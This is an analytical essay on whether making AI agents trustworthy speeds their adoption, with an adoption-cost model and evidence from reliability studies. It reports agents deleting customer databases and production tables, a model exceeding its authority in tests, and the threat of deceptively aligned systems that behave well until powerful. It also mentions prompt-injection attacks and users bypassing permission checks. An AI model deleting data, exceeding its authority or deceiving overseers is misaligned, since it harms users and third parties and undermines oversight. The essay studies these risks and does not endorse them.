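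Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He was also increasingly certain that others would have developed RLHF anyway. His view is close to the moderate form of the reply, that trustworthiness has only a small effect on how fast AI spreads. He didn't claim the effect was zero. When a commenter argued that work others would have done anyway must be neutral, Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters.

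Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano accepted that this might be 2% to 5% of a year's total. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. That estimate covers the whole release, and RLHF was only one part of it.

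Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between an economically viable product and an unviable one. This would be strong evidence for the speed-up claim, but it depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. But they write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that alignment has been instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models.

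### The argument that unreliability limits adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the field. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results, lost its license and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

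Four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits. Regulators could also take away a car company's license, while makers of coding agents have no such license. A crash is also easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and the market did little to punish companies for them. Agent failures fall somewhere in between. PocketOS noticed its missing database within hours, but its founder and Railway still disagreed about who was at fault. If an agent leaks a password, the owner may never learn how it got out.

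In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and four other researchers published measurements of agents' reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They define reliability by four questions:

- Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
- Does it cope when conditions change?
- Can it recognize when it is likely to fail?
- How bad are the consequences when it does fail?

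Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the group's results in a post, *New Paper*. The group tested agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. The agents did general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

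Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly. Many agents that could solve a task failed when they tried it again, and consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. Most agents coped well with a crashed server but did much worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. On one of the two benchmarks, most models were no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models have come out since, so these figures may understate the reliability of current agents.

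Rabanser and colleagues conclude that unreliability will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy, but they expect the barrier to be much lower when a person reviews the output. A coding assistant that suggests a bad variable name is a nuisance because the programmer can correct it, whereas nobody is there to correct an agent that runs a factory unsupervised. Their argument is therefore consistent with wide use of unreliable agents, as long as people check the work.

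Tecla's July 2026 newsletter, *Why AI agents keep getting stuck in pilot mode*, reports that Bryan Silverthorn, who directs work on autonomous agents at Amazon, called reliability rather than intelligence the biggest barrier to production. It also repeats Cisco's figures that 85% of enterprises were piloting agents and only 5% had successfully deployed them. These figures are hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that 40% of large companies were scaling agents, so the two surveys must have used very different samples or definitions.

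Wide use also doesn't guarantee much finished work. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Arachne doubts that slow adjustment explains the gap, since developers had already put a lot of effort into working with AI. Unreliable code might explain part of it, but so might design and testing, if agents speed those up less than coding.

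### A model of one user's decision

Others reply that people don't need to trust agents before using them. They cite Replit, whose revenue kept growing after its agent deleted a customer's data, and developers who had heard of such incidents but still approved agents' actions without close review.

But a person can know that an agent is unreliable and still have good reason to use it. In a simple model, a user adopts an agent if:

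benefit per task > chance of failure × loss from a failure × share of the loss the user bears

Suppose an agent saves its user $20 per task but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the user's data each time. A shop whose data is worth $100,000 expects to lose $10 per task, so it adopts the agent, while a clinic whose data is worth $300,000 expects to lose $30 and refuses.

| | Shop's expected loss per task | Clinic's expected loss per task |
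|---|---|---|
| Failure chance 1 in 10,000 | $10: adopts | $30: refuses |
| Failure chance 1 in 20,000 | $5: adopts | $15: adopts |
| Failure chance 1 in 10,000, others bear 70% of the loss | $3: adopts | $9: adopts |

The shop already uses the agent despite knowing that it could destroy the shop's data. If the developer halves the chance of failure, the clinic adopts the agent too. Wide use of unreliable agents is therefore compatible with the speed-up claim.

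The clinic also adopts the agent if other people bear 70% of the loss, even though the agent hasn't improved. The clinic expects to gain $11 per task, but its patients and others expect to lose $21. For everyone combined, the expected loss is $30 per task and the expected gain is $20.

How much safety speeds up adoption depends on how many potential users resemble the clinic. If 950 out of 1,000 have $100,000 at stake and 50 have $300,000, halving the failure chance raises the number of users from 950 to 1,000, or about 5%. If 50 have $100,000 at stake and 950 have $300,000, the number rises from 50 to 1,000. Each user reasons the same way in both cases, so even understanding one customer's decision perfectly wouldn't settle the dispute.

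The model also shows why sales figures are hard to interpret. The clinic would adopt the agent if its chance of failure halved, or if its savings doubled to $40 per task. An outsider who sees only that the clinic signed up can't tell which happened. The difference matters to everyone else because the clinic's expected loss is $15 per task in the first case and $30 in the second.

Users can also choose how closely to supervise an agent. Suppose the clinic can pay $5 per task for a reviewer who catches two-thirds of the failures. At a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, its expected loss falls from $30 to $10 and it comes out $5 ahead, so it adopts the agent and keeps the reviewer. If the failure chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the reviewer prevents only $2 of expected losses for $5, so the clinic drops the review. The agent then works unsupervised, a change that doesn't show up in the number of users.

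The model simplifies real decisions. Most users don't know the failure chance, and a company that a single deletion would ruin should require a larger margin than the model uses. As a rough guide to how reliable an unsupervised agent has to be, the clinic breaks even without a reviewer at one failure in 15,000 tasks, or 99.993% success. Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Their figures cover every error, though, while the model includes only those that destroy data.

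### Competition, employers and other people's losses

Competition can make a user adopt an agent that would otherwise be too risky. If the clinic loses $15 of business per task to a faster rival that uses an agent, adopting one is worth $35 rather than $20, and the $30 risk becomes acceptable even though the agent is no safer than before.

Competitive pressure also weakens supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI loses much of its value if a person has to approve every action, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with the first outcome, but they might have done so even without competition.

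Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have competed at the expense of safety before, in steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In their account, this was possible because other people bore the losses from accidents and buyers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was. This competition ended once regulation made the companies bear the losses. In the model, such a rule would raise the clinic's share of the loss from 30% back to 100%, and the clinic would stop using the agent until the agent improved. If liability rules had that effect on real companies, the strong form of the reply would be wrong.

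The people harmed by an agent's mistakes often had no say in its use. When PocketOS lost its database, its clients' customers arrived to collect cars and found no bookings. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) encourages people to build tools with code they have never read if a bug would hurt only themselves, but he calls the same practice "grossly irresponsible" when the software handles other people's information.

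Usage figures also include people whose employers chose the agent for them. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. That one decision adds as many as 550 users to the total, though some of them may not trust the agent at all. The company may still have considered safety carefully, and it did choose a setting in which a classifier checks actions. A company that required its staff to use agents in bypass mode would be better evidence that trustworthiness doesn't matter.

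### Past luck mistaken for safety

Users decide whether to adopt an agent based on how often they think it fails, which may be far from the real rate. If the clinic wrongly believes that the agent fails once in 20,000 tasks, it will adopt the agent, but its real expected loss will still be $30 per task. A frightening news story can have the opposite effect and put people off an agent that is no more dangerous than before.

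Experience corrects these beliefs slowly when failures are rare. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, about 90% of users will see no failure in their first 1,000. At the 95% confidence level, 1,000 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 30 in 10,000. A user would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who later found an attack on auto mode, thinks companies are making this mistake. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he borrows sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people coming to treat departures from safe practice as normal. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Booster seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and managers came to accept the damage.

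Rehberger argues in an essay that companies treat a model's output as dependable because it usually is, drop human oversight because nothing went wrong last time, and then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025) endorsed the essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until an attack caused serious economic harm. In a 2026 podcast that Lenny's Newsletter transcribed, he discussed his prediction of a "Challenger disaster" for AI.

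By May 2026, Willison had noticed that as coding agents became more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for software that other people depend on. He compared this to working in a large company, where he wouldn't read another team's code unless it caused trouble. But unlike an agent, a team has a reputation to protect and can answer for its mistakes. He worried that each success made him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

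Some of this trust is justified. Willison was describing routine requests that he had repeatedly seen agents handle correctly. A developer who writes as rob137 (2026), in *Today's Bite Point*, made a similar case for bypass modes, which he thought had become standard because the calculation changes "when the risky thing stops failing." A long run of successes is good evidence of how an agent will handle similar work, but if nobody has yet planted an instruction for the agent to find, we can learn almost nothing from those successes about how it would respond to one.

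A dangerous setup can also produce a clean record. At the company Salomon and colleagues described, agents deleted two temporary production tables. Reviewers found the deletions authorized and harmless, so they recorded no security incident. That was correct under the company's rules, but a manager who later checked the incident count would have found none.

This habit would explain why people who care about safety keep using unreliable agents, since they would underestimate the danger. In that case, one well-publicized disaster could reduce use sharply, which the strong form of the reply doesn't predict.

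### Whether people trust agents too little

Anthropic claims there is the opposite problem, a "deployment overhang" in which agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, users overestimate the danger, and some are turning down benefits that would outweigh the risks.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. These figures fit the speed-up claim at least as well as they fit an overhang, because they show that people gave the agent more freedom as it improved, not that it could have handled still more.

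Anthropic also compared METR's five-hour estimate with the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, but cautioned that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent worked. The two would be consistent if the agent did five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR also tested models in an idealized setting, where mistakes had no real consequences.

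The steady growth of the longest stretches is better evidence because it suggests that some users were slow to use abilities the models already had, though Anthropic also gave other explanations.

Rabanser and colleagues published results in the same month that count against the claim, though they don't mention it. If agents often fail on a task they have solved before, a user who saw one succeed has good reason to keep watching. Supervision would also take less work if agents could tell when they were likely to fail, because people could check only the doubtful cases, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were worst at this. Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its limits. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

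Whether agents spread regardless of trustworthiness may differ between fields. A programmer can have an agent run its code and see whether it works, which is why Willison remarked that "programmers have it easy." In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly there. Programmers could therefore be too cautious about using agents even if hospitals are about as cautious as they should be.

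If the overhang is real, trustworthiness research might do little to speed up deployment for a while, because users don't yet rely on their current agents as much as they could. Publishing good test results or offering a free trial could do more. But if Rabanser and colleagues are right, actual failures hold users back, and fixing them would speed up deployment.

### What each form of the reply has to show

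The strong form of the reply, that trustworthiness has no effect, would require nearly every potential user to resemble the shop, ignore the risk entirely, or bear almost none of the loss. Nuro is a counterexample because it held back unattended agents until it had a safeguard. So are the companies that gave up some of their agents' usefulness to limit the possible loss. Replit's growth doesn't show that trustworthiness has no effect, because new customers with little to lose could have outnumbered the people with valuable data who turned the product down.

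The moderate form is about quantity, so individual refusals can't settle it. Testing it requires a change that makes an agent safer but no more capable or cheaper, followed by a count of new users and the work they hand over. Replit's separate databases and Claude Code's auto mode came close to such a change because neither required a better model. But Replit soon improved its agent as well, and companies chose whether to adopt auto mode.

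Even a clean test would need careful interpretation, because a count of auto mode users would not show whether the safeguard led them to give agents autonomy sooner. Anthropic writes that Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks altogether. For engineers who would have bypassed the checks anyway, the safeguard did not lead to earlier autonomy, but at Nuro it did.

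Evidence that people knowingly keep using untrustworthy agents is enough to support the weak form of the claim. Lemkin went back to Replit while saying publicly that he didn't trust its agent. The developers who had heard of incidents are less clear evidence, because they may have thought their own agents were safe enough.

### Everyday reliability and catastrophic risk

Everyday reliability is different from the alignment that would prevent rare, irreversible harm. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, use "safety" to mean that an agent's failures do limited damage, and explicitly exclude alignment.

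Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary adoption will filter out dangerous systems. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of anything important. They expect that every system will have to prove itself with small responsibilities before it gets large ones.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such a filter can work. The model exceeded its authority in tests, and OpenAI never released it to customers. But the filter catches only faults that appear while the stakes are still low. A deceptively aligned system, which behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, would pass every early test and be given more responsibility each time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard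 it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

The two camps differ over whether developers can find hidden faults before agents gain much power. If they can, faster adoption of reliable agents is mostly good. If they can't, people will trust agents with large tasks because they were reliable in small ones, which is a bad reason, and research that improves reliability could increase the danger.

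Self-interest does little to stop users from adopting untrustworthy agents. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing $1 billion of damage, and the company using it can lose no more than the $300,000 it owns. The company's expected loss is 30 cents per task, so it would adopt the agent to save $20 per task even if it knew the exact odds. The expected loss to everyone combined is $1,000 per task.

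However, work on everyday failures may also reduce rare ones. An agent that learns to stop and ask before exceeding its authority may be less prone to both. But progress on one kind of failure doesn't always carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted planted instructions in Wang and colleagues' tests and still made ordinary mistakes.

Researchers who hold back such work to delay deployment may not gain much, either. Christiano warned in 2023 that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang of its own. People would spend longer underestimating what AI could do, and change would come later but more abruptly. For agents, this would mean companies waiting for a dependable product and then handing over a great deal of work at once, to more powerful models than they would have started with. One commenter objected that a delay would still be worthwhile if people used it to decide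 not to rush ahead.
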